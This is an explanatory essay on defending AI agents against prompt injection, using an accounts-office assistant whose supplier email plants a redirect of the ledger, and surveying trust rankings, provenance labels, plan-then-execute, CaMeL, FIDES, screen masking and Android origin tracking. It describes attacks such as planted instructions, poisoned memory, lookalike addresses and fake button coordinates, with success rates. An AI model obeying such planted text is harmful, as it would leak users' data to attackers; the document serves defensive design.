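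For the third step, a sensible rule is to give a route no more authority than its least trusted writer deserves. If that makes a route useless, the designer can try to split it, for instance by separating colleagues' mail from strangers' mail. The user's authority also has limits. Dehghantanha places user input outside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. The bookkeeper may set the goal, but ordinary software should still check whether her account is allowed to send the ledger.

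The fourth step needs the most precision. The list has to name the details of the task, because a false address can pass as one of them, as it could with PIPETTE. *APEX* (2026), a defence for agents, does this for each argument of a tool call, meaning each blank that the model fills in. Before the agent reads any outside text, the system turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and, for every argument, where its value may come from.

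For the accounts office, the contract would permit one email. The recipient must come from the auditor's address book entry, and the figures from the amounts in the supplier mail. The contract would allow no attachment, because the bookkeeper asked only for totals. It would therefore block the planted paragraph, which tries to set a recipient from mail and add an attachment. The security argument for *APEX* depends on the contract matching what the user meant, so if the contract is wrong, the protection would be wrong too.

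### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Designers can start from the rankings that model makers publish. OpenAI reports that training on tasks that involve such rankings makes models more resistant to injection. The table compares OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, with Anthropic's equivalent for the Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in June 2026.

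| Text | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's published rules | "Root" rules outrank everything; others rank lower | Highest trust, though Claude may object to what it thinks wrong |
| A message in the conversation that claims to come from the maker | "System" level, if it arrives in a system message | Suspect unless verified |
| The developer's text | "Developer" level, below system | Like a message from a fairly trusted employer |
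| The user's typing | "User" level, below developer | Like a message from a fairly trusted adult member of the public |
| Files and tool results | No authority by default | Information, not commands |
| Model output | No authority, including the model's own earlier messages | Information, when helper agents return it to the main agent |

OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "system" differently. OpenAI reserves system messages for itself and gives developers a separate, lower level. Developers, whom Anthropic calls operators, usually write in the system prompt on Anthropic's models. In the accounts office, the system text comes from the developer, so it belongs in the third row under either scheme.

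OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in a strict order, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Anthropic describes its order as "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. OpenAI also gives no authority by default to text in quotation marks or in a data format such as JSON, even inside the user's own message. An interface can show this boundary fairly easily, because software can detect quotation marks. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of who has which role in the conversation.

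Both companies want the model to treat instructions in an email as information. For the accounts office, this agreement, shown near the bottom of the table, matters more than the companies' differences. A designer who wants the assistant to obey some outside text has to say so through a channel that already has authority.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the editions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. The rule about controlling and reporting side effects has moved from root to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice, given what users could already allow, but it is another reason to have ordinary software enforce limits on sending mail.

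These rankings describe how models are meant to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition of its guidelines, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. One reason, according to Ye and colleagues' work with role probes, is that a text's style can affect how a model ranks it more than the tag that is supposed to set its rank.

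### The accounts office, channel by channel

Here is the list for the bookkeeper's request.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Authority | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text | The developer | Yes | The assistant's job, limits and tools |
| Typed request | The bookkeeper | Yes, within the developer's limits | The goal and its details |
| Pasted text | Whoever wrote the original | None until she adopts it | Only a detail she points to |
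| Attached file | Everyone who can edit the file | None unless she lends it some | Only details she names |
| Supplier mail | Anyone who knows the firm's address | None | The amounts in the total |
| Web page | The site's owner and often its visitors | None | Nothing in this task |
| Tool description | The tool's publisher | Only over how to call that tool | The form of a call |
| Tool output | The tool, and everyone whose text it returns | None | The facts that the call was meant to fetch |
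| Stored memory | The assistant, from anything it has read | That of the text behind each entry | Details that she typed or confirmed |
| Another agent's message | Its operator, and everyone whose text it has read | None | The facts that someone asked it for |
| The model's own earlier output | The model, after reading all of the above | None | Nothing |

Some rows overlap. For example, supplier emails reach the model inside a tool output. The mail software generated the count of nine emails in that output, but the suppliers wrote the emails themselves. When text belongs to two rows, the stricter row should apply.

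Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because developers think of them as part of the program. Under OpenAI's scheme, a system or developer message lists the tools and explains how to use each one. If the developer copies in an outside publisher's description without quoting it, the description gains the developer's authority. A sentence such as "always send a copy of the result to this address" could then take priority over the user's instructions. The designer should let a description determine the form of a call, such as which date format to use, but never whether to make the call.

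The last row limits the authority of the assistant's own plan because the assistant writes that plan after reading the mail. The swindler's email can lead it to write "next, send the ledger to the auditor", and that step then looks like the assistant's own idea. An agent has to act on its plans, but a plan should count only as far as it follows from the bookkeeper's request.

The same reasoning applies to messages between agents. Anthropic lets a main Claude agent instruct the helper agents it starts, but treats what they return as information. So if the accounts assistant has a helper read the attachments, the helper's reply cannot add a task.

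### Text that the user pasted but did not write

In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes a list of productivity tips and asks for an email that summarises them. The list ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward whatever turns up. In the response OpenAI recommends, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the instruction and asks whether the user wants it carried out.

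OpenAI expects the model to work out which part of a message was pasted and to treat that part as if it were in quotation marks. The model has to guess who wrote what, and a planted sentence in the user's own style would be hard to catch. The application can mark pasted text more reliably because it can tell pasting from typing. It can put the pasted text in quotation marks, or in the special block that OpenAI provides for untrusted text, before the model reads it.

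But people also paste their own words. If the bookkeeper drafts her request in a notes program and copies it over, an assistant that treats every paste as data may summarise her instructions instead of carrying them out. So the assistant should treat pasted text as data by default, but let her deliberately mark it as her own instructions. A long passage needs more care, because she may not have read all of it.

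### "Read this file and follow its instructions"

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. The bookkeeper might attach the firm's month-end checklist and ask the assistant to follow it. Her typed request has authority, and it gives the checklist some authority too. If the agent could never take instructions from files, it couldn't carry out this ordinary request.

The month-end checklist should have only the authority the user meant to give it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's preferences in quotation marks, and the developer allows them to affect only style. The preferences tell the assistant to use a set thank-you phrase and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discount. Similarly, the checklist may determine how the assistant orders the suppliers and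 rounds the totals, but if it names a new recipient, the assistant should stop and ask.

A file can also change after the user last read it. OpenAI describes a user who tells the assistant to apply the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has edited the wiki to include orders to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should notice that these orders make no sense as security procedures and check with the user. That works when the planted order is absurd, but a single altered address on a checklist would look normal. The assistant would be safer following only the version the user has read and asking again if the file changes.

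Users often give a model permission to follow instructions from a source without saying so. A programmer who asks a coding agent for a new feature expects it to follow AGENTS.md, a file of notes for such agents that projects keep with their code. OpenAI accepts this as implied permission, but says the model should trust an AGENTS.md file in the current project more than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page not at all. The model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those clearly unrelated to the task, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious harm. Otherwise, it should act on its best guess and tell the user that it did.

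This is reasonable advice for a model, but hard to show on a screen. A user can see that she attached a checklist and told the assistant to follow it, but she can't easily see when the model has inferred a permission she never expressed. For actions that are hard to undo, the designer of the accounts assistant should therefore accept only permissions the user has given explicitly.

### Pages with several writers

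Suppose a supplier's website has a page with a button for downloading an invoice and, below it, a comment thread where any customer can write. An agent that uses the site has to read the button's label and rely on it. It has no reason to act on the comments, but the label and the comments reach the model in the same tool output.

Neither the site's own controls nor the comments on the page may change the agent's goal. Once the bookkeeper has asked for the invoice, the controls may determine how the agent reaches it, but the comments may not change anything the agent does. This requires software that can tell the two apart and hide or mark the comments. If the software can't, the agent should trust the whole page only as much as its least trusted writer. The agent may still read the page, but it needs a justification other than the page's text for any consequential click.

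### Memory that comes back as a preference

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how Forcepoint's researchers planted a false entry in the long-term memory of a travel assistant. The attacker publishes a web page that looks like an emergency travel advisory but contains hidden text. A browser tool downloads the page, and another program extracts all the text, visible and hidden, which the model receives as plain text. The assistant then saves the planted part as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake provider.

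This was a demonstration, and ITPro gives no success rate. Still, the mechanism is simple and would work as well through the firm's mailbox. In March the assistant reads a note about the auditor's new address and saves it. In April the address comes back among the bookkeeper's preferences, and nobody checking that month's mail would find an attack.

A stored memory should never have more authority than the text it came from. "Round to whole euros" is a preference if the bookkeeper typed it, but the auditor's supposed address remains a claim from a supplier's email, however long the assistant has stored it. Software can apply this rule only if it saves the origin along with the note. Forcepoint proposes scoring each memory for risk, then rejecting the risky ones, quarantining them, marking them as untrusted or asking the user. This is less reliable than judging by origin because the score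 depends on the content, and a changed email address looks like ordinary business.

OpenAI's October revision also adds a section on using context, memory and personalisation in proportion to the task and with respect for the user's control, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In one of the document's examples, the model can compare job offers using a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it. Showing such assumptions would also give the bookkeeper a chance to notice that her assistant was about to use an address she had never supplied.

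### Trusted, true and permitted

If every untrusted fact were kept out of the agent's decisions, the accounts assistant could do nothing, because the amounts it has to add up are all in mail from outside. *APEX* makes the same point about summarising a web page. The summary has to depend on the page, so a defence cannot reject information merely because it is untrusted.

The solution is to separate three properties that people often confuse. Text is *trusted*, in the sense used here, if it came through a channel with authority. It is *true* if what it says about the world is correct. An action is *permitted* if the user has allowed it.

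Text can be trusted, true, or permitted for a particular use without being the other two. If the bookkeeper mistypes a date, the text is trusted but false. A genuine supplier's message about its new bank account may be true, but nobody has permitted the assistant to change the payment records. The amount on an inflated invoice is untrusted and false, yet the assistant may include it in the total.

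Anthropic separates reliability from authority in a similar way. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of a poor website, but it should treat instructions from either as information only. In the *APEX* design, the record of a tool call can establish a fact but never grants authority. The agents in Boots's study failed to make this distinction.

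Permission to use information doesn't make it true, though. The guarantee in the *APEX* paper doesn't cover harm that occurs when the user has permitted both the action and the use of the information. Its example is a user who asks for a reply based on an email thread whose contents the attacker controls. The inflated invoice is another example, so the firm needs an accounting check, such as comparing each invoice with an order.

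### How a wrong assignment shows itself

If the list gives too little authority, ordinary tasks fail. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant table with the login details in a local file. A defence that trusts only the user's request blocks the booking because it cannot verify the email address and password, which come from the file. Zhang and Lu also tested existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which outside sources often contain harmless instructions that the agent needs. CaMeL, which takes its security policy mainly from the user's request, finished none of the tasks.

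Their own system starts with the user's request and adds outside information as the task goes on. A small trained model divides each tool result into pieces and keeps only those the task needs. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDyn, the system cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 4.4 per cent, and the agent's task completion rate rose by 10 per cent.

A boundary that moves with the task can therefore avoid much of the blocking. But Zhang and Lu's filter selects for relevance, on the grounds that planted instructions usually diverge from the user's goal. The note in the supplier's email doesn't diverge from that goal, since it concerns the auditor and sending figures, so a relevance filter might well let it through. Relevance would be a fourth property on the list above, and like the other three, it doesn't grant permission to give instructions.

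If the list gives a channel too much authority, nothing visibly fails. The assistant reports that it has sent the totals, and the only trace may be an address in the sent folder that nobody at the firm typed. To find such cases, the designer has to trace each recipient, amount and attachment in finished tasks back to the channel that supplied it. If the list does not allow that channel to set the value, the software is not enforcing the list. If the list does allow it and the result still surprises the bookkeeper, the list itself is wrong.

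The two errors don't get equal attention. The bookkeeper complains the same day if the assistant refuses to read an invoice, but authority granted by mistake can go unnoticed. A designer who adjusts the list only in response to complaints will therefore keep loosening it. Too much blocking can also weaken the boundary. If the assistant won't use a supplier's instructions, the bookkeeper may paste them into the request box to get her work done. Unless the software treats pasted text as data, the assistant will then treat the supplier's instructions as hers.

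## Keeping track of where text came from until the agent acts

The list of channels helps only if, when the assistant is about to send an email, the software still has a record of which channel each part of it came from. By then the text has passed through a search, a model and perhaps a stored note, and its wording doesn't show its origin. Without that record, the software can't enforce the list, and the interface can't reliably show the bookkeeper where the text came from.

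### Labels that the model cannot change

A *trust label* is a mark that ordinary software keeps beside a piece of text, outside the model, to record whether the text is trusted. A supplier can't forge it by typing, and the model can't rewrite it. *Provenance* is the fuller record of where a piece of text came from and what went into it. Software can work out the label from the provenance, but not the reverse. The label is enough to block an email, but the software needs the provenance to show the bookkeeper that an address came from the ninth email.

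Showing the label to the model and relying on the model to follow it is much weaker. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, tried this on a modified version of Android. An agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B had to send a message, and text in another app was meant to change the recipient. When the researchers labeled that text as untrusted for the model, a plainly worded attack failed in all ten trials. Of four reworded versions, two succeeded in all ten trials, and the other two succeeded in three and five trials.

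In other trials, software at the receiving end checked a signed record of the apps involved and refused calls that involved an untrusted app unless the user had confirmed them. The model chose the attacker's recipient in all ten trials, but no message reached the attacker. The test equipment supplied the record, so the trials show only that the check works when the record is correct.

An agent makes most of its values from other values, such as a total from nine amounts, so the software needs a rule for labelling the result. Suppose it makes $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and untrusted ranks below trusted. Then

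$$L(y) = \min\big(L(x_1), \dots, L(x_n)\big)$$

The result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. A summary, a translation or a rounded total from an untrusted email is still untrusted, because the email's author could have influenced it. An untrusted label doesn't mean that anything is wrong, since the eight genuine invoices have the same label as the fake one.

### Nine mails, step by step

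Suppose that ordinary code carries out the bookkeeper's task, and that only the firm's staff can edit the address book.

| Step | Value | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request | The bookkeeper's typing | Trusted |
| 2 | The mailbox search | The request | Trusted |
| 3 | Nine mails | The suppliers' text | Untrusted |
| 4 | Nine amounts | One mail each | Untrusted |
| 5 | The total | Nine amounts | Untrusted |
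| 6 | The recipient | The request and the address book | Trusted |
| 7 | The body of the outgoing mail | The total | Untrusted |

The send tool can now simply require a trusted recipient and allow untrusted text in the body. The mail to the auditor passes. A mail to the swindler's address fails because that address came from the ninth mail, so the software doesn't have to notice the odd letter in the address.

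But in the assistant described at the start, one model reads the request and all nine mails, and then writes the whole tool call. The label of the call is therefore

$$L(\text{call}) = \min(\text{trusted}, \text{trusted}, \text{untrusted}, \dots, \text{untrusted}) = \text{untrusted}$$

The software labels the recipient untrusted even if the model copied the auditor's real address from the address book, because it can't trace the address through the model to the input it came from. For the same reason, it labels everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including its next plan, its notes for next week and the sentence telling the bookkeeper that it has finished. If the send tool requires a trusted recipient, the assistant can't do its job, but without that requirement the label doesn't protect anyone.

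Ahn and Lee ran into this problem when they let Android supply the record of sources. Their monitor listed every app whose content the agent had read in the past 60 seconds. If any listed app was untrusted, the monitor withheld all calls with side effects, because the trials gave the user no way to confirm them. It stopped all 19 attack calls, which came from two small models, but it also stopped all 20 legitimate messages, because the agent had read untrusted content before sending each one. When a harmless task began within the 60 seconds, the monitor withheld its calls too, because the earlier task's sources were still on the list.

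A finer record would avoid the carry-over between tasks, but it wouldn't solve the main difficulty, which is that legitimate tasks often need values the user didn't supply. Ahn and Lee also examined the sensitive arguments, such as recipients, amounts and account numbers, in the correct solutions to the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. Of 81 such values, 44 appeared in the mails, files and calendars but not in the user's request. For example, one user asks for a meeting with "the same participants" as an earlier one, and only the calendar lists them. With a narrower definition of a sensitive argument, the count was 25 of 57. These counts come from text matching, so they don't prove where an agent would get each value, but a rule that rejects every outside value would clearly block a lot of legitimate work.

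### Planning before the mail arrives

One solution is to have the model decide what to do before it reads any untrusted text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They accept that agents built this way can't do arbitrary tasks, and they discuss this trade-off through ten case studies.

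The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. It suits a help desk that sends customers to the right settings page, but it doesn't work for the bookkeeper, who needs the model to read something.

In *plan-then-execute*, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before any tool returns anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and one to email the result to the boss's address. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't add a third call or change the address. In the accounts office example, the plan would be to search the mailbox and send one email to the auditor. Because no step opens the ledger, the swindler's paragraph can't make the agent send it.

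The pattern still lets the attacker influence the body of the mail. It also gives no protection if the bookkeeper pastes a poisoned passage into her request, because the model builds the plan from that request. And some jobs can't be planned in advance. If she asked the assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers wanted, the plan would depend on their mail.

### A reader without tools

The agent still has to read untrusted text such as invoices. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model that never receives that text plans and calls tools. The split follows Biba's 1977 computer security principle that a high-integrity component must not read lower-integrity data.

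For the bookkeeper's task, the privileged model could write a short program:

```
mails = search_mail(folder="suppliers", since="Monday")
total = 0
for m in mails:
    total = total + reader("What is the amount due?", m, type=number)
send_mail(to=address_book("auditor"), body=total)
```

Each call to `reader` starts a fresh run of the quarantined model on a single mail, and the software rejects any answer that isn't a number. The ninth mail can therefore affect only its own amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this arrangement map-reduce, after a method for spreading a computation over many machines. The swindler can still get a false figure into the total, as an ordinary fake invoice would.

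When the answer has to be free text, the quarantined model can put it in a named variable. The privileged model passes the name along without seeing the contents, and ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs. This keeps planted sentences away from the privileged model, but it doesn't make the value safe to use. If the program has the quarantined model look up the auditor's address in this week's mail, the variable might hold the swindler's address, and the software would send the totals there.

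### Checking labels at each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES, both published in 2025, add trust labels to this split. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole program in advance. An interpreter then runs it, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. If the policy says the recipient must not come from supplier mail, the interpreter would block a call that uses the swindler's address as the recipient. If the policy and the program are correct, planted text can't add a step or supply an argument reserved for trusted sources.

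FIDES's planner works step by step instead of fixing the program in advance, and the software hides untrusted tool results from it behind variables. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes FIDES's check as allowing a consequential call only if both the planner's input and the relevant arguments are trusted enough. Checking the planner's input matters because untrusted text can influence a decision without appearing in any argument.

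Neither design ensures that permitted data is correct. A short answer can also do damage if the plan depends on it. Suppose the program uses a second address if any email reports that the auditor is on leave. Both addresses are trusted, but the swindler can choose between them by controlling a single yes-or-no answer. Seip and colleagues make the same objection to defences that rely on keeping the quarantined model's answers short.

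CaMeL's failure on every task in Zhang and Lu's tests suggests that the loss of usefulness can be severe, though those tasks suited it badly. CaMeL-CUA, a version for agents that work by looking at a screen, has to write its program without seeing the page. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) report that it finished an average of 13 per cent of 400 web tasks, against 55 per cent for an unprotected agent. Some of the gap may be because its planner was always GPT-5, while the other agents used newer models, but Seip and colleagues found a similar gap with newer planners. The closest figures here for FIDES come from their own screen-reading agent, which uses FIDES's checks. It does better than CaMeL-CUA but still much worse than an unprotected agent on ordinary work.

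### What "secure" means for an agent that has to share something

All these designs are meant to provide security, which is harder to define than it seems. The classical definition, *noninterference*, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant cannot meet this requirement if its job is to answer meeting requests with the times its user is free, because those times are private data.

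Counting an agent as insecure whenever it obeys a planted instruction is also too strict. If a stranger plants the order "send your calendar", and the assistant would have sent the calendar in reply to a polite request, the stranger gains nothing by planting the order.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin. The twin, or *reference agent*, runs the same plan under the same runtime checks, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Take two possible states of the user's private data, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. They leak if the attacker can send the same text in both cases and see different results. The real agent is *relatively secure* if

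$$\text{Leak}_{\text{agent}}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Leak}_{\text{reference}}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \quad \text{for all } \sigma_1, \sigma_2$$

In the accounts office, let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be two different ledgers. The reference agent mails the totals to the auditor, and the swindler receives nothing whichever ledger the firm has. The hijacked agent mails the ledger itself to the swindler, who can then tell the two apart, so the agent fails the test. Nobody had to list what the agent may disclose, because the task without the injection determines that.

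The definition can accept an agent that discloses much more than the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret code and answers yes or no, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole code. The real agent still passes, because for any two codes, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol points this out and defines a stricter version for cases where the amount disclosed matters.

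His main theorem is about a *fence*, a check that takes tools away from the agent. Any plan is relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes, if the fence permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read. If an agent reads a stranger's mail, then a secret, and only then gives up its send tool, an instruction planted in the mail could make it send the secret before it loses the tool. Giving up the tool between the mail and the secret isn't enough either, because the agent may still hold private data from an earlier session.

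Such a fence doesn't help the accounts office. The assistant has to read the mail before it can send the totals, and by then the send tool is gone. This loss doesn't affect whether the agent meets the definition, since the reference agent loses the same tool. As Dongol says, a monitor that refuses every call is secure in this sense, so the designer has to measure separately whether the agent still gets its work done.

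The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the theory, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents. This makes a logical error unlikely, but the theorem holds only under certain assumptions. It assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a model that tries something else after a refusal, as agents often do. It also assumes that the attacker sees only the messages that get through. An attacker who can time those messages, or who sees an error message for each refused call, may learn more.

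The theory covers only leaks. If a planted order made the agent delete the week's invoices, the theory would not count the deletion as a violation. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for the twin to run. Among other things, the theory assumes that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see. This matters to interface designers because a reply that loads an image from the attacker's server breaks the assumption.

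### When trusted and untrusted text share a picture

Mail software can provide the sender, subject and body as separate fields, and the agent's software can label each one. A *computer-use agent* looks at screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. It gets much less information about where text came from, because the site's own "Send" button and a stranger's comment are pixels in the same image.

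This gives the attacker a second target, because planted text can change where the agent clicks as well as what it decides to do. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated the second attack on CaMeL-CUA, using a forum task in which the agent had to vote for a particular post. They planted a notice saying that the voting buttons had moved, with false coordinates. In four runs out of five, the agent clicked the button that votes against a different post. Its program hadn't changed and still called for a vote in favour, but the model that finds buttons on the screen had relied on the notice.

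Three systems from 2026 try to restore the boundary by covering the untrusted parts of the screen before the planning model sees it. They differ in how they decide what to cover.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the site's owner to identify untrusted content, because the owner knows which parts of a page display other people's text. On each of three large sites, 15 to 30 rules were enough to mark every untrusted element. The software replaces each marked element with a numbered placeholder. The agent can send a question about a placeholder to a quarantined model, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

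On ten purpose-built sites, three commercial models completed about as many tasks with masking as without. Masking multiplied the cost per task by 1.05 to 1.84. On a copy of the programming site GitLab, the agents got stuck on a few tasks that needed free text, such as a contributor's name, until the researchers allowed such answers if the user approved them.

Nikolić and colleagues then planted attacks with 12 different goals on GitLab. Without a defence, 17 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded. That fell to 8 per cent with a warning in the prompt and to 0 per cent with masking. When the researchers deliberately left only the element holding the attack unmasked, the rate was 6 per cent, but with so few attacks that can't be distinguished from the rate for the warning alone. More important than the figures is that masking works however clever the attack is, as long as the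 labels are right, whereas the 6 per cent depends on this model and these attacks.

Masking also leaves the agent open to wrong answers from the quarantined model. If the agent has to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles" but the project names are masked, it asks the quarantined model the same yes-or-no question about each name. An attacker who can get a false yes from that model makes the agent invite the colleague to the wrong project.

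**Secure-CUA.** Choudhary and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, with 231 entries for four sites. As in the earlier system, software covers the untrusted regions. The planning model then writes a small program for the next action only, using what is still visible. The program fixes in advance which questions it will put to the covered regions and how it will use the answers. If $o^T$ is the visible part of the screen and $o^U$ the covered part, the action is

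$$a = f_{\text{act}}\big(o^T, f_{\text{end}}(o^U)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{end}}$ takes a value from the covered part and $f_{\text{act}}$ uses it. The planner must choose both before the software retrieves the value, and it never sees the value. When the bookkeeper's agent copies an invoice amount into a web form, the invoice determines the digits but not the field they go into. A separate model finds that field on the covered screenshot, so it never sees a false notice about moved buttons.

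Because the planner writes a new program at each step, it can adapt to a page it didn't expect. The agent finished 53.6 per cent of tasks on average, almost as many as the unprotected agent's 55.1 per cent. The completion rate fell by up to 13.4 points with Claude Opus 5 but rose on all four sites with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks took about three times as long as they did without the protection.

The 6,000 runs behind these figures contained no attacks. Choudhary and colleagues base their claim of security on a proof, which assumes that the rules cover every region an attacker can write to. If the rules miss a region, its text goes straight to the planner and the proof no longer applies. The study doesn't measure how often the agent would then obey instructions in that text.

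**SA-CUA.** Unlike the other two systems, Seip and colleagues' software starts with the page's content covered and uncovers only what a rule identifies as the site's own. A gap in the rules makes the agent less useful, whereas in the other two systems it would let an attack through. The rules apply to the *accessibility tree*, a description of the screen that operating systems provide for screen readers, so the method also works outside the browser. A language model proposes the rules from a copy of the tree in which software has replaced each piece of text with its length, so an attacker can't use planted text to persuade the model to uncover it. A later check against the real text can remove rules but not add them.

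On 160 screens labelled by hand, this method left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid 56 to 77 per cent of the trusted items on web pages, depending on the model that proposed the rules. When the same researchers tested the automatic labelling that Nikolić and colleagues suggest for sites whose owners provide no labels, it hid only about 5 per cent of trusted items but left 37 to 44 per cent of the untrusted free text visible.

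Nikolić and colleagues had reported much lower miss rates for their own method: zero on Reddit, 6 per cent on Booking.com and 8.5 per cent on GitLab. They counted types of element on three sites. Seip and colleagues counted every visible item on 115 web screens, used different models and defined untrusted text more broadly. They are also a competing team. Neither result gives a general error rate, but automatic labels like these can't support a guarantee of no misses.

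SA-CUA can also mark an outside value as trusted without involving the user. One component, which never sees the value, works out from trusted sources what it should be, and ordinary code then compares the two. The swindler's address would fail this check because it doesn't match the one in the firm's contact book. An attacker can cause a refusal but can't get a value of their choosing accepted. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-27B as planner, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

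| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted orders posing as part of the task: attacks that succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same test: tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Planted values, such as lookalike addresses: attacks that succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Same test: tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Desktop tasks without attacks: completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
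| Ten test sites without attacks: completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The last two rows show the drawback. Many everyday tasks depend on outside information that no trusted source can confirm, such as a seller's description of a used laptop, and SA-CUA doesn't complete them. The system also protects only against outside manipulation, so it doesn't stop the agent from posting something confidential in public by mistake.

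Of the published attacks, the planted values are closest to the accounts office case. Seip and colleagues tested ten of their hardest attacks on two commercial models, with the maker's safeguards switched on. All ten failed against Claude Opus 5, but two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's.

### What an Android agent learns about its sources

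The rules in every system so far depend on knowing where a piece of text came from. On a phone, that information may be lost before the text reaches the agent's software. Many Android agents read the screen through the accessibility interface, and many apps display web pages using a component called WebView. A page can contain a frame from another site, such as an advertisement, and the browser tracks the *origin* of each part, meaning the protocol, host and port it came from.

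Ahn and Lee built a page with a frame from a second origin and compared the information available in the browser with what an accessibility service received. In the browser, the page and the frame each reported their own origin correctly. The accessibility service received both texts with the name of the app that displayed them, their position and their role on the page, but no origin. They found the same on an unmodified Android 16 system with an older WebView. They checked a limited set of fields and cut long values short, so they don't rule out that some Android interface could supply the origin.

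The interface shows that a frame exists but not which site it came from. Software could therefore treat all framed content as untrusted, but it couldn't accept a frame from the firm's bank and reject one from an advertiser. For the same reason, the agent's screen can accurately show the bookkeeper which app displayed a sentence, but not which site the sentence came from.

Even a correct origin would answer only one of four questions that the study separates:

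| Property | Question | How it could fail in the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which app or document supplied this text? | An advertisement inside a supplier's page passes as the supplier's text |
| Derivation | Did this argument come from the user's request or from something the agent read? | The auditor's address in the call came from a mail |
| Authorisation | Did the user approve this action, with this object and this recipient? | A genuine total goes to someone the bookkeeper never named |
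| Freshness | Is this still the text that the user approved? | The invoice page changes between approval and payment |

Checking the source therefore can't replace checking authorisation. In Ahn and Lee's formula, software should allow an action only if its source is eligible *and* the user has authorised the task. The previous section made a similar distinction between trusted text and permitted actions. Derivation and freshness concern what happens later, while the agent handles the text.

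The researchers also built a prototype that keeps track of the origin until the agent acts. A modified browser records where each object came from, and the app that carries out the action checks that record first. In 24 trials with a live agent, the model never chose a forbidden object, so the evidence that the check blocks anything comes only from calls the researchers made directly. The prototype also has two weaknesses. Nothing proves that a record came from the browser, and the software doesn't capture the text and its origin at the same instant, so a page could change in between.

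To catch changes made after the user approves a text, software can take a fingerprint of the approved text and check it again just before acting. If the text has changed, though, the agent has no approved version to send. The software can instead keep a copy of what the user approved and act on that. Keeping a copy is better for the bookkeeper's totals, provided the software stores their origin with it.

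## Showing the boundary on the screen

When the accounts assistant is ready to send the totals, its software may have recorded that the recipient came from the address book and the amounts from nine supplier emails. The bookkeeper can't use that record unless it appears on her screen. In an ordinary chat window, she sees one column containing her request, a line about a mailbox search and an answer. That column separates instructions from data little better than the row of tokens the model reads.

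The principles for a better display are older than language models. In *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*, Yee (2002) proposed ten principles for software that acts with a user's authority, and five apply directly to an agent that reads outside text.

| Principle | What it asks for | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The user can easily review who is acting and with what authority | She can see that the assistant has read nine outside mails and may send one |
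| Identifiability | Different things look different, and nobody can fake the difference | A supplier's sentence never looks like hers |
| Trusted path | Nobody can imitate the channel between the user and the part of the system that manages authority | No mail can draw a false list of permissions |
| Revocability | The user can take authority back | She can withdraw the permission to send |
| Appropriate boundaries | The interface draws distinctions that matter to the user | The screen separates her orders from supplier text, but doesn't separate PDFs from spreadsheets |

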